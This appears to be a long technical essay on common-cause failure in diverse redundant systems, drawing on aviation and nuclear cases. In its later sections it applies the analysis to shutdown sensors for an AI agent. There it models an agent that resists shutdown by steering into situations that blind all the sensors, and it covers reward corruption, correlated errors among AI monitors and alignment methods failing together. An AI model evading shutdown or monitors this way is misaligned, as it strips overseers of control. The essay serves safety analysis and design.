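Their suggested value for C is 0.00001, which doubles the earlier figure to 0.00002. They take it from British guidance for civil nuclear plants, which recommends that assessors never claim a probability below 0.00001 for common-cause faults, however good the evidence.

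The assessor in the example cannot use such a low value of C. A 1% doubt about the requirements makes C 0.01, which is ten times the failure probability of the network program alone, so the assumption-free bound of 0.001 is the better claim. Even a C of 0.00001 limits what the assessor can claim, as the beta factor does. If pA and pB both improve to 0.0001, their product falls to one in 100 million, but the claim for the pair stays at about one in 100,000.

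Accidents and near-accidents show why C should not be treated as negligible. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped in flight because their tanks were empty, although there was plenty of fuel in others. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the one that appeared healthier was in charge, but it could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its low-fuel alarm unless both control computers had failed. The same mistaken way of judging a computer's health had therefore disabled both the control system and its backup. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

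In 1997, a monitor on an American Airlines Airbus A300 worked as specified but made an emergency worse. Its designers had assumed that roll rates above 40 degrees per second were physically implausible, so they made the monitor treat such readings as a failed data connection and trigger a reset. The aircraft had stalled and was rolling that fast, and the reset blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. Proving that the monitor met its specification would not have revealed the mistake, because the mistake was in the specification.

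To avoid guessing a value for C, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) let the assessor state a separate confidence for each channel. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 0.0001 and 90% confident that pB is below 0.0001. The chance that at least one of these claims is wrong is at most 5% + 10%, however the doubts are related, so the assessor can be 85% confident that the pair fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. Littlewood and Rushby summarise the rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". This confidence statement cannot replace the average that a risk calculation needs, because it allows up to a 15% chance that the pair fails more often, possibly much more often.

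Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, relax the requirement that one channel be perfect. It need only be *quasi-perfect*, with a failure probability so small that it will almost certainly never fail during the lifetime of the systems that use it. This suits engineers who cannot believe that any software is free of faults.

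If neither channel is simple enough for this approach, an assessor can still express a partial belief in independence. Suppose that each of two channels fails with probability 0.01, and that the assessor is 90% sure that they fail together no more often than independent channels would. For the remaining 10%, the only safe assumption is that the pair is as bad as one channel. The pair's failure probability is then at most

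0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109.

Testing reduces this figure quickly. After 1,000 demands without a joint failure, the probability of joint failure is about 0.00014 under the most pessimistic view consistent with the assessor's starting beliefs. With no prior belief about dependence, the same test would support only an upper bound of 0.003, at 95% confidence. But the claim rests on the 90%, and nobody knows how to justify such a number. The programs from the 1986 experiment form 162 pairs that combine a Virginia program with an Irvine program. Popov and colleagues found that 126 of these pairs failed together no more often than independence predicts, but they warn against assuming similar proportions elsewhere.

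### Three versions or one good one

Diversity costs money that a developer could instead spend on making one program better. In *Are N average software versions better than 1 good version*, Les Hatton (1997) analysed the data from the 1986 experiment, in which failures were far from independent, and still favoured several versions. In the abstract of the published article, *N-version Design vs. One Good Version*, he concludes that diverse channels are "significantly superior to even the current state of the art" and cost-effective in the long run, especially where failures are expensive.

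On average, the students' programs failed 19 times less often when combined by voting, so a single program beats the vote only if it is more than 19 times as reliable as an average one. Hatton's conclusion therefore assumes, beyond the data, that even the best development methods don't achieve such an improvement. In practice, it is hard to tell whether this is true.

*N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), a post on Lee Pike's blog, takes the opposite side. It accepts that voting improves reliability but argues that even a small correlation between faults makes the improvement too small to justify the cost. It cites a 2001 article in which Lui Sha almost always preferred spending a limited budget on one reliable program rather than on three that vote. As an example of a common misreading of the 1986 experiment, Popov and colleagues quote the post's claim that multiple versions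 are "not effective" at detecting errors unless their faults are uncorrelated.

Whether three programs with voting are more reliable than one program written on the same total budget depends on how much a program improves with extra effort. Suppose that failures are inversely proportional to effort. Each of the three programs, written with a third of the budget, will then fail three times as often as the single program. If voting cuts failures 19-fold, the three together still fail about six times less often than the single program. The single program is more reliable only if tripling the effort cuts its failures more than 19-fold.

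Voting reduced failures only threefold for the programs that AI agents wrote in 2026, so under the same assumption the two ways of spending the budget are about equal. But Shape of Code points out that language models have made programs much cheaper to produce, and cost was long the main obstacle to writing several versions. So far, though, the cheapest versions have gained the least from voting.

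Bishop compares a single program with a majority vote of three by the probability that they are fault-free. If each separately written program is fault-free with probability p, at least two of the three are fault-free with probability p²(3 − 2p). For p = 0.5, the vote is no better than one program. For p = 0.9, the risk of not having a fault-free majority is about three times lower than the risk that a single program is faulty, and for p = 0.99 it is about 30 times lower. Diversity therefore adds most when the programs are already good, which Bishop calls paradoxical. He admits that this is a gambler's argument, and that it assumes the same p in both cases, although the money spent on three programs could have paid for more testing of one.

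### Diversity as a way to cut uncertainty

Developers starting a project do not know how reliable the finished program will be. Popov and colleagues argue that they should judge diversity by how much it reduces the risk of a bad result. Average failure rates are a poor guide to that reduction.

In calculations for pairs combining a Virginia program with an Irvine program, the average pair was 64 times less likely to fail on a single demand than the average program. Over 10,000 demands, its risk of at least one failure was only ten times lower. In the long run, 78% of programs and 22% of pairs would fail, so pairs were only 3.5 times less likely to fail. The advantage shrinks as demands accumulate because a few bad programs account for most failures, but even fairly good programs fail eventually. The long-run figure is the relevant one for a system that must never fail, such as an aircraft's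 flight controls.

Popov and colleagues also warn against carrying ratios from experiments over to industrial projects. The average pair's failure probability was 64 times lower than the average program's, but 30 times higher than it would have been if the programs failed independently. If better methods cut each program's failure probability by a factor of 100, keeping the first ratio constant would predict a failure probability of about 10⁻⁷ for the pair, while keeping the second constant would predict about 10⁻⁹, and there is no theory for choosing between them.

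A pair fails at most as often as its better program, so it can miss a reliability target only if both programs miss it. If the two programs come from separate projects that succeed or fail independently, the probability that the pair misses the target is at most the product of the probabilities that each program misses it. This assumes independence in how well the projects turn out, and the finished programs may still fail on the same inputs.

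If a customer wants to be 90% sure of getting a system with no faults that matter, a single program must have a 90% chance of being fault-free. Two programs in a one-out-of-two arrangement need only a 68% chance each, because 0.32 × 0.32 is about 0.1. Each program needs a 54% chance in a one-out-of-three arrangement (Popov and colleagues print 46%, which is the permitted chance of failure) and an 80% chance in a two-out-of-three vote. These lower targets are valuable because a high chance of success on one project is hard to guarantee. Forcing the teams to use different methods usually strengthens this protection, unless the developers already know which method is better and would choose it anyway.

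Diversity can also increase a project's commercial risk. Regulators often require both programs to pass acceptance, so if each has a 5% chance of rejection, the chance of a delay is nearly 10%.

### What aircraft makers and nuclear regulators chose

Boeing and Airbus made opposite spending decisions. Boeing's 777 uses a single flight control program compiled for different types of processor. This protects against faults in the processors and compilers, but any mistake in the program itself is present in every channel.

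Airbus pairs computers that run different software. As on the A310, a pair disconnects if its computers disagree too much, and another pair with a different mix of software takes over. Bishop notes that this design works well for continuous control, where small differences between correct answers do not matter. At a railway junction, by contrast, two programs may each make a safe choice about which train goes first and still disagree.

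Littlewood and Rushby report that Airbus's diverse flight controls had apparently suffered no critical failure in very extensive service by 2012. That record is weaker evidence than it may appear, because by Ladkin and Littlewood's table it takes 300 million hours without failure to support a rate of one in 100 million hours at 95% confidence, and aircraft rules require one in a billion. In 2008 an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because of a poor algorithm for filtering false spikes out of the angle-of-attack data. The accident shows how a single program that processes sensor data can undermine diverse channels. It isn't evidence against diversity, because this part of the software had no diverse backup.

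Nuclear designers can make more use of diversity because either of two systems can put a reactor into a safe state. In Canada's CANDU reactors, two diverse computer systems trigger separate shutdown mechanisms, so their outputs never have to agree. At Sizewell B, the regulator required the complex primary system to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. Testers ran 5,000 simulated demands to support that figure at 99% confidence, slightly more than the 4,600 needed.

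The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission relies less on such numbers. According to an NRC research report on digital protection systems, software may fail from different causes and in different ways than the analogue equipment it replaces, which makes it harder to include in a plant's risk assessment. Since 1993 the Commission's policy has required applicants to assume that a shared software fault disables the redundant digital channels, and to show that the plant remains safe in each accident they analyse. Under the 1993 policy, if the fault would disable a safety function, the applicant had to provide a different means of performing that function or an equivalent one.

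The Commission widened this policy in 2023. Applicants may now use risk assessments to show that a shared failure matters little, and may rely on measures other than diversity if they can justify them. The more a shared failure would add to the plant's risk, the stronger that justification has to be.

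## Diverse shutdown sensors and an AI agent that can influence them

Suppose the machine in the shutdown example is a computer running an *AI agent*, a program that pursues a task by choosing its own actions. The agent keeps running only if the push-button, the network program and the speech program all miss the shutdown command. The three sensors have little in common in their design, and no field record shows how often devices this different fail together. But some evidence indicates what they probably still share.

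### What unlike sensors still share

Designers usually start by isolating redundant parts from common causes of failure. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, call this "separation" and expect it to be incomplete. For example, two intrusion detectors, which are programs that watch a network for signs of attack, can run on different computers but still have to cope with the same amount of traffic. The shutdown sensors have more in common than these detectors do.

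| What the sensors share | How it could affect all of them | Why it belongs on the list |
|---|---|---|
| The definition of a stop command | Designers leave out the same kind of command, such as a request to pause | All seven faults left in the PODS reactor programs came from the requirements |
| The team's picture of how a command arrives | Nobody expects a very long command, or two at once | Five of the twenty NASA teams mishandled cases in which four comparisons failed |
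| Test cases | A gap in the tests leaves the same gap in every sensor | Popov and Littlewood's model of shared tests |
| Maintenance | One wrong procedure, or one neglectful manager, affects every sensor | Three unlike devices failed at Texas City |
| Power | One bad supply silences them together | Two groups of nuclear level instruments lost their signals through a shared voltage feed |
| Network | Heavy traffic delays or drops their reports | Littlewood and Strigini's intrusion detectors |
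| Clock | Programs reject genuine commands as out of date | Analogy with the power supply |
| The system that receives their reports | It ignores a correct report | The Airbus A340's warning computer ignored a low-fuel alarm |

Maintenance is the best-supported of these entries, because maintenance or operation linked the failures in 64% of the nuclear level-sensor events. The clock is the least supported, since it is only plausible. If the push-button's relay cuts the agent's power directly, several entries do not apply to the button, because it needs no network, clock or receiving program. It still depends on maintenance and on the designers' assumption that someone will be near enough to press it.

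These shared conditions matter more because operators don't give stop commands at random moments. At the Buncefield fuel depot, the separate switch was needed because the gauge had stuck. Likewise, an overloaded or overheating computer centre may both lead the operator to stop the agent and cause the sensors to fail. A monthly test on a quiet morning doesn't check the sensors under those conditions.

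### One situation that defeats all three

Let the *situation* x include everything that affects the sensors when a command comes: its wording, the noise in the room, the load on the network, the state of the equipment. In situation x the sensors miss the command with probabilities θ_A(x), θ_B(x) and θ_C(x), and P(x) is the probability that x is the situation at that moment. This is the difficulty model again, with a separate difficulty function for each sensor:

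P(all three miss) = sum over all x of P(x) θ_A(x) θ_B(x) θ_C(x).

The formula assumes that the sensors fail independently within a single situation. Littlewood and Strigini apply the same model to two intrusion detectors, where x is the next attack, and call this assumption an idealisation. To make it more reasonable, they include shared influences such as traffic in the description of x.

Suppose each sensor misses 1% of commands. If the failures were independent, all three would miss one command in a million. Suppose also that one situation, which holds for one command in 10,000, makes each sensor miss 90% of the time. To keep the average at 1%, each must miss about 0.99% of commands in all other situations. Then

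P(all three miss) ≈ 0.0001 × 0.9³ + 0.9999 × 0.0099³ ≈ 0.000073 + 0.000001 = 0.000074.

That is 74 times the figure for independent failures, though many designers would still accept one missed command in about 13,500. The one bad situation causes nearly all of these missed commands, but it is hard to find in the sensors' separate records because it causes less than 1% of each sensor's misses. A test of 10,000 ordinary commands has a 37% chance of not including the situation.

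The next table changes only how often the bad situation holds when a command comes.

| Share of commands given in the bad situation | One sensor misses | All three miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0099 | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.000074 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.019 | 0.0073 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.099 | 0.073 |
| All | 0.90 | 0.73 |

If the bad situation is rare in tests but occurs in one emergency out of a hundred, each sensor's miss rate less than doubles, while the rate at which all three miss rises about a hundredfold. Monitoring each sensor separately would give little warning of this.

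### An agent whose actions change the situation

So far, the bad situation has depended on chance. But some of an agent's actions may change what the sensors can detect. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider it unclear whether and when current training methods will produce AI systems that resist shutdown, although they cite some evidence for it. Suppose this agent does prefer to keep running and can bring about the bad situation whenever it likes.

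The last row of the table then applies, and the sensors miss 73% of commands. That is nearly 10,000 times the rate in ordinary operation, although nobody has altered or damaged a sensor. P(x) has changed, but the three functions θ have not. Extra sensors with the same weakness hardly help. A fourth lowers the rate to 66%, and it would take 22 sensors in total to get below 10%.

A failure rate measured in ordinary operation is an average over the situations that occur there, so it doesn't apply when an agent influences which situations arise. This is true of the rate for a single sensor, the rate for all three together, and any beta factor calculated from them. Even a long test of the complete arrangement in ordinary operation would not help, because it would correctly measure the 0.000074 average but not the failure rate when the agent influences the situations.

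Security engineers face the same difficulty, since attackers choose their attacks. Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability still applies, because it describes the uncertainty of the system's owner, who does not know what comes next even though the attacker may. Some security engineers reject probability altogether, and Littlewood and Strigini compare this to the older objection that software failures are "systematic" and therefore beyond statistics. They do accept that intrusions differ from accidental failures in one respect. After intruders discover a weakness, they may exploit it intensively until someone repairs it, so the chance of a first intrusion is a poor guide to the chance of a second. In the shutdown example, the next command is as likely to succeed after an accidental miss as it was before, but less likely to succeed after a miss that the agent caused and can cause again.

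The agent need not intend any of this, or know that there are sensors. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that learn by trying to maximise a numerical reward. In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game earned a high score by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, while losing every race. In a hypothetical example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. In both cases the agent prefers exactly the situations where the measurement is wrong, which would be very unlikely if errors were scattered at random. By the same reasoning, an agent that collects reward only while it runs could learn to favour situations in which nothing has stopped it, including those where the sensors miss commands.

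In Everitt and colleagues' model, each state of the world has a true reward, and a *corruption function* determines the reward that the agent observes there. They measure performance by *regret*, the true reward an agent loses compared with one that knows its environment perfectly. If any corruption function is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent, because the observed reward gives no information about the true reward.

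They then made the problem much easier by assuming that only a few states could be corrupt, that good states were plentiful, and that the agent could go anywhere and stay there. An agent that tried to maximise the true reward, treating the observed reward only as evidence, still did almost as badly as possible in the worst case. With n states that might be corrupt, it could lose a fraction 1 − 1/n of the available reward, because it would settle in whichever state looked best, and that state could be corrupt.

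An agent that wants to obey the operator may not make up for weak sensors. If it treats the sensors' reports as evidence of what the operator wants, and all three miss the shutdown command, it has no evidence that there was one and carries on in good faith. Such an agent has no reason to seek out situations where all the sensors fail, but it may not notice when it is in one.

### Sensors with different blind spots

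Everitt and colleagues also found conditions under which the problem can be solved. An agent that sees the reward of a state only while it is in that state cannot check whether the reading is false. If it can learn about the state from elsewhere, it can find the true reward in two ways. It can observe the state from a place that the designers have made safe from corruption. Or, if at most q places give false readings, it can observe the state from more than 2q places and take the majority reading, since the correct readings will outnumber the false ones. For shutdown sensors, these correspond roughly to a channel that the agent cannot affect and a set of sensors that no single situation can blind.

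Littlewood and Strigini call the second approach "tailored diversity". It goes further than forced diversity because the designers know roughly where each channel is weak and choose the others to be strong there.

Suppose each shutdown sensor has a bad situation of its own, in which it misses 90% of commands while the other two miss their usual 0.99%. Whichever of these situations the agent brings about, all three sensors miss with probability

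0.9 × 0.0099 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.00009.

| | Ordinary operation | Agent always reaches the worst situation |
|---|---|---|
| One bad situation shared by all three sensors | 0.000074 | 0.73 |
| A separate bad situation for each sensor | 0.000001 | 0.00009 |

An assessor who doubts that the sensors fail independently within a situation can use a weaker claim. Littlewood and Strigini sort attacks into types and note that, for any type, two detectors together cannot miss more often than the better of them. They average this limit over the types. If an agent can choose the type, the average no longer applies, and the limit becomes

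P(all miss) ≤ the largest value, over all types of situation, of the best sensor's miss rate.

This is 0.0099 for the sensors with separate bad situations. It is much higher than 0.00009, but it doesn't depend on how their failures are related.

Testing should therefore cover each type of situation separately. Showing with 95% confidence that the sensors together miss less than a fraction t of commands takes about 3/t commands without a miss. For a limit of 1% in each of 50 types, that is 300 commands per type, or 15,000 in all. If the 15,000 commands came from ordinary operation instead, they would support a claim of less than one miss in 5,000, but they would include a situation as rare as the one in the example only once or twice. Littlewood and Strigini complain that published tests of intrusion detectors often give only average performance. They single out one test for classifying its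 results, but suspect that its eight categories of attack were too broad.

Tailoring also has difficulties. An agent that can bring about all three bad situations at once is back at 0.73, so the designers must work out which situations can occur together. If the types are broad, the agent may end up in the worst part of a type that is safe on average, so Littlewood and Strigini suggest splitting types further by conditions such as light or heavy load. They acknowledge that nobody can know the functions θ fully. Engineers can at least look at which cues each intrusion detector relies on and guess what it will miss. Littlewood and Strigini found that designers of software written in several versions rarely attempt even this.

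The best set of sensors may not contain the sensors that are best on their own, because the set's miss rate also depends on how the sensors' weaknesses overlap.

### A channel the agent cannot affect

Suppose now that sensor C misses commands at the same rate p_C in every situation that the agent can bring about. Its probability then comes out of the sum:

P(all three miss) = p_C × (sum over all x of P(x) θ_A(x) θ_B(x)) ≤ p_C.

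If p_C is 0.01 and the other two sensors keep their shared weakness, the worst case falls from 0.73 to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0081. The worst case cannot exceed p_C, however the agent behaves and however weak A and B are.

Designers must then justify the claim that the agent cannot affect C. If there is a 2% chance that they are wrong, and that C has the same weakness as the others, the worst case is

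0.02 × 0.73 + 0.98 × 0.0081 ≈ 0.023.

Making C ten times more reliable would only lower this to 0.015. Most of what remains comes from doubt about whether the agent can influence C, and that doubt limits how low the result can go, much as the beta factor does.

A simple channel that may have no design faults is especially useful here. Littlewood and Rushby's upper limit on a pair's failure probability is the complex channel's failure probability multiplied by the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. An agent that selects situations could push the first of these up to 1, leaving only the probability of imperfection. In their illustration, this raises the limit from 0.00001 to 0.01. Unlike an ordinary failure rate, that 0.01 doesn't depend on how often any situation arises, because a perfect design fails in none of the situations that the claim of perfection covers. The claim has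 to cover the situations an agent could create, and physical damage needs separate treatment.

The button's relay might be such a channel if it acts directly on the power supply. If it reports to a program that also handles the other sensors, that program becomes a single point of failure. Littlewood and Strigini show how redundancy can become a weakness with the thirteen root servers of the Domain Name System. Any one server can provide the service, so local fires and equipment failures are very unlikely to stop it. But attackers who steal computing power around the internet can overload all thirteen with much less effort than attacking thirteen buildings would take. And if corrupt data can spread between servers, an attacker can start with any of them. Shutdown sensors would have the same weakness if a report of "no command" from one could cancel another's "stop".

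Designers might limit how hard the agent pursues the best outcome instead of strengthening the sensors. Everitt and colleagues analyse *quantilisation*, an idea from earlier work in which an agent chooses at random among all the options that look good enough. Suppose that the shutdown agent has 1,000 acceptable situations and that one of them blinds the sensors. All three sensors then miss a command with probability about 0.001 × 0.73 ≈ 0.0007. That is ten times the rate in ordinary operation but a thousandth of the rate for an agent that always reaches the bad situation. In the simplified setting of Everitt and colleagues' theorem, a quantilising agent loses at most about 6% of the available reward if 0.1% of states are corrupt. The result requires many good options and few corrupt ones, and Everitt and colleagues describe the version for more realistic environments as unsuitable for practical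 use.

### Sensors that are themselves AI models

A program that recognises a spoken "stop" or interprets a typed message may be a large AI model, and an obvious way to add diversity is to pair it with a model from another company. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) lists components that two AI systems may share: the underlying model and its version, the data used to align it, the tools it connects to, the filters around it and the computers it runs on. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the beta-factor model to these components, so adding AI reviewers that share them cannot reduce the rate at which all the reviewers miss a problem below the part caused by the shared components. If shared components cause 90% of a reviewer's misses, as they assume for two systems of the same model family, a second reviewer reduces misses by only about 10%. Removing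 shared components helps, but they warn that reviewers with no component in common can still miss the same hard cases.

Measurements on language models support this warning. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice would have given 33%. On another set the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. One pair with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

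A shutdown sensor has only one wrong answer when a command comes, so the more relevant measure is how often two models are wrong on the same item. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. Each model was wrong on about a third of the items. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they erred on exactly the same items. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item.

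Kohli converts the correlation into a number of independent votes. For k models whose errors have average correlation φ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

which gives 2.18 for the nine models. However many models of this kind join the panel, the number cannot exceed 1/φ, about 2.6, a ceiling like the 1/β of the beta-factor model. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%.

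Kohli also asked whether the models found the same items hard. Grouping the items by how much the people disagreed explained only 7% of the gap between the actual vote and an independent one, and finer groups explained 13.5%. A designer therefore cannot find the items that many models fail on by asking which ones people find hard. This is consistent with the difficulty model, which counts an item as hard if many *models* fail on it.

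If two sensors each miss a fraction p of commands and their misses have correlation φ, both miss with probability p² + φp(1 − p). With p = 0.01 and φ = 0.39, this is about 0.004, so the second sensor reduces missed commands by a factor of only about 2.5. This is a rough guide, because recognising a stop command is much easier than the task Kohli set, and the correlation might be quite different when errors are rare.

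Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), fifteen leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions, a rate of 0.033. A standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation between pairs predicted 0.0011, thirty times lower. The gap remained when the group contained only one model from each family. Similarly, in the shutdown example, a rare situation that defeats every sensor adds little to the correlation between any two of them but accounts for nearly all of the chance that they all fail.

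Better models may not be more diverse. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion for 130 models. Its measure removes the agreement that accuracy alone produces, since two models that are each right 90% of the time would be expected to agree on at least 81% of questions by chance. The study compared each model only with models of similar ability from other developers, and their mistakes overlapped more as accuracy increased. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

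In the programming experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, however, the stronger models' failures least resembled those of other models. On ordinary tests, the shared failures of the least similar pair of models were 0.80 standard deviations above chance, compared with 2.40 for the most similar pair of weak models. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only multiple-choice questions, and there are more ways to get a program wrong than a multiple-choice answer. Neither result shows how two speech recognisers would behave.

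A less accurate second sensor can be the better choice if its errors overlap less with those of the first. Suppose two sensors each miss 1% of commands and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. Both then miss a command with probability 0.0041. If a designer replaces the second with a sensor that misses 3% of commands, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the first, that probability falls to about 0.0015.

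A correlation measured on one task may not hold on another. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, and an average of 0.90 among a group of other models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.74 between models with those two names on 568 forecasting questions. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. A designer who wants two AI sensors that make different errors would have to measure how closely their errors correlate on stop commands, in the kinds of situation an agent might produce.

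An AI system that monitors the agent and decides whether to stop it has a further problem, because it may resemble the agent. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. A monitor that resembles the agent would tend to accept the agent's errors as correct because it would make them too.

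### Training as another layer of protection

Designers also train the agent to accept being stopped, and whether the sensors face ordinary situations or the worst one depends largely on whether that training works. Each share in the table can therefore also be read as the chance that training has produced an agent that always brings about the bad situation. If that chance is 1 in 100, the chance that the sensors miss a command is 0.0073, the same as if the bad situation arose by accident for one command in a hundred.

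Developers who don't trust any single training method can combine several, but this redundancy depends on the methods not failing together. Dung and Mai examined seven methods for making AI systems behave as intended and asked which of seven general conditions could make each one fail.

Three of the methods share nearly all their weaknesses. In the first, people rate a model's outputs and training rewards the outputs they prefer. In the second, another AI model rates the outputs according to written principles. In the third, a weaker supervisor provides the training examples for a stronger model. The last two methods are vulnerable to the same six conditions, and the first is vulnerable to five of them. The conditions include a model that pretends to be aligned from early in its training, and tasks whose results are as hard to check as to produce. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the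 standard training process that all three methods depend on. They warn that these shared weaknesses make it risky to rely on the methods together.

Other methods complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, and in representation engineering, researchers alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. According to Dung and Mai's table, debate could expose a deceptive model, while representation engineering is safer than debate under most of the other conditions. But six of the seven methods, including these two, are vulnerable to a model that behaves well in training and generalises badly to new circumstances. The exception is a proposal for an AI that explains and predicts but does not act, which would probably be less capable and so less attractive to build.

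The size of the overlap affects the shutdown calculation. Suppose a developer uses three training methods, and each has a 10% chance of failing to prevent the agent from steering toward the bad situation. If the methods fail independently, all three fail with probability 0.001, and the sensors miss a command with probability 0.0008. If the methods always fail together, the same sensors miss a command with probability 0.073, which is about ninety times higher.

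Dung and Mai's table cannot show which figure is more accurate, because it lists only whether a condition threatens a method, not how likely the condition is or how often the method would fail under it. In the launch interceptor experiment, four programs had the same fault but rarely failed together, so methods that share a weakness may still rarely fail together. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some of its entries are open to dispute. For example, the table lists iterated amplification, in which a person breaks tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, as safe from deception and collusion, but they write that it may be prone to both.

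There is some evidence that different safety methods can work in similar ways. Researchers had proposed unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, as a complement to refusal training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Goel and colleagues mention a study that found the two had functionally similar effects.

Training failures also last longer than sensor failures. A sensor that misses one command may catch the next, and a bad situation may pass. If a model has learned to behave well only in training, that flaw affects every command an operator gives it, so repeating the command gives little further protection. An assessor would do better to add the probability of this flaw to the result than to multiply by it, as with the possibility that both channels share a misunderstanding of the requirements.
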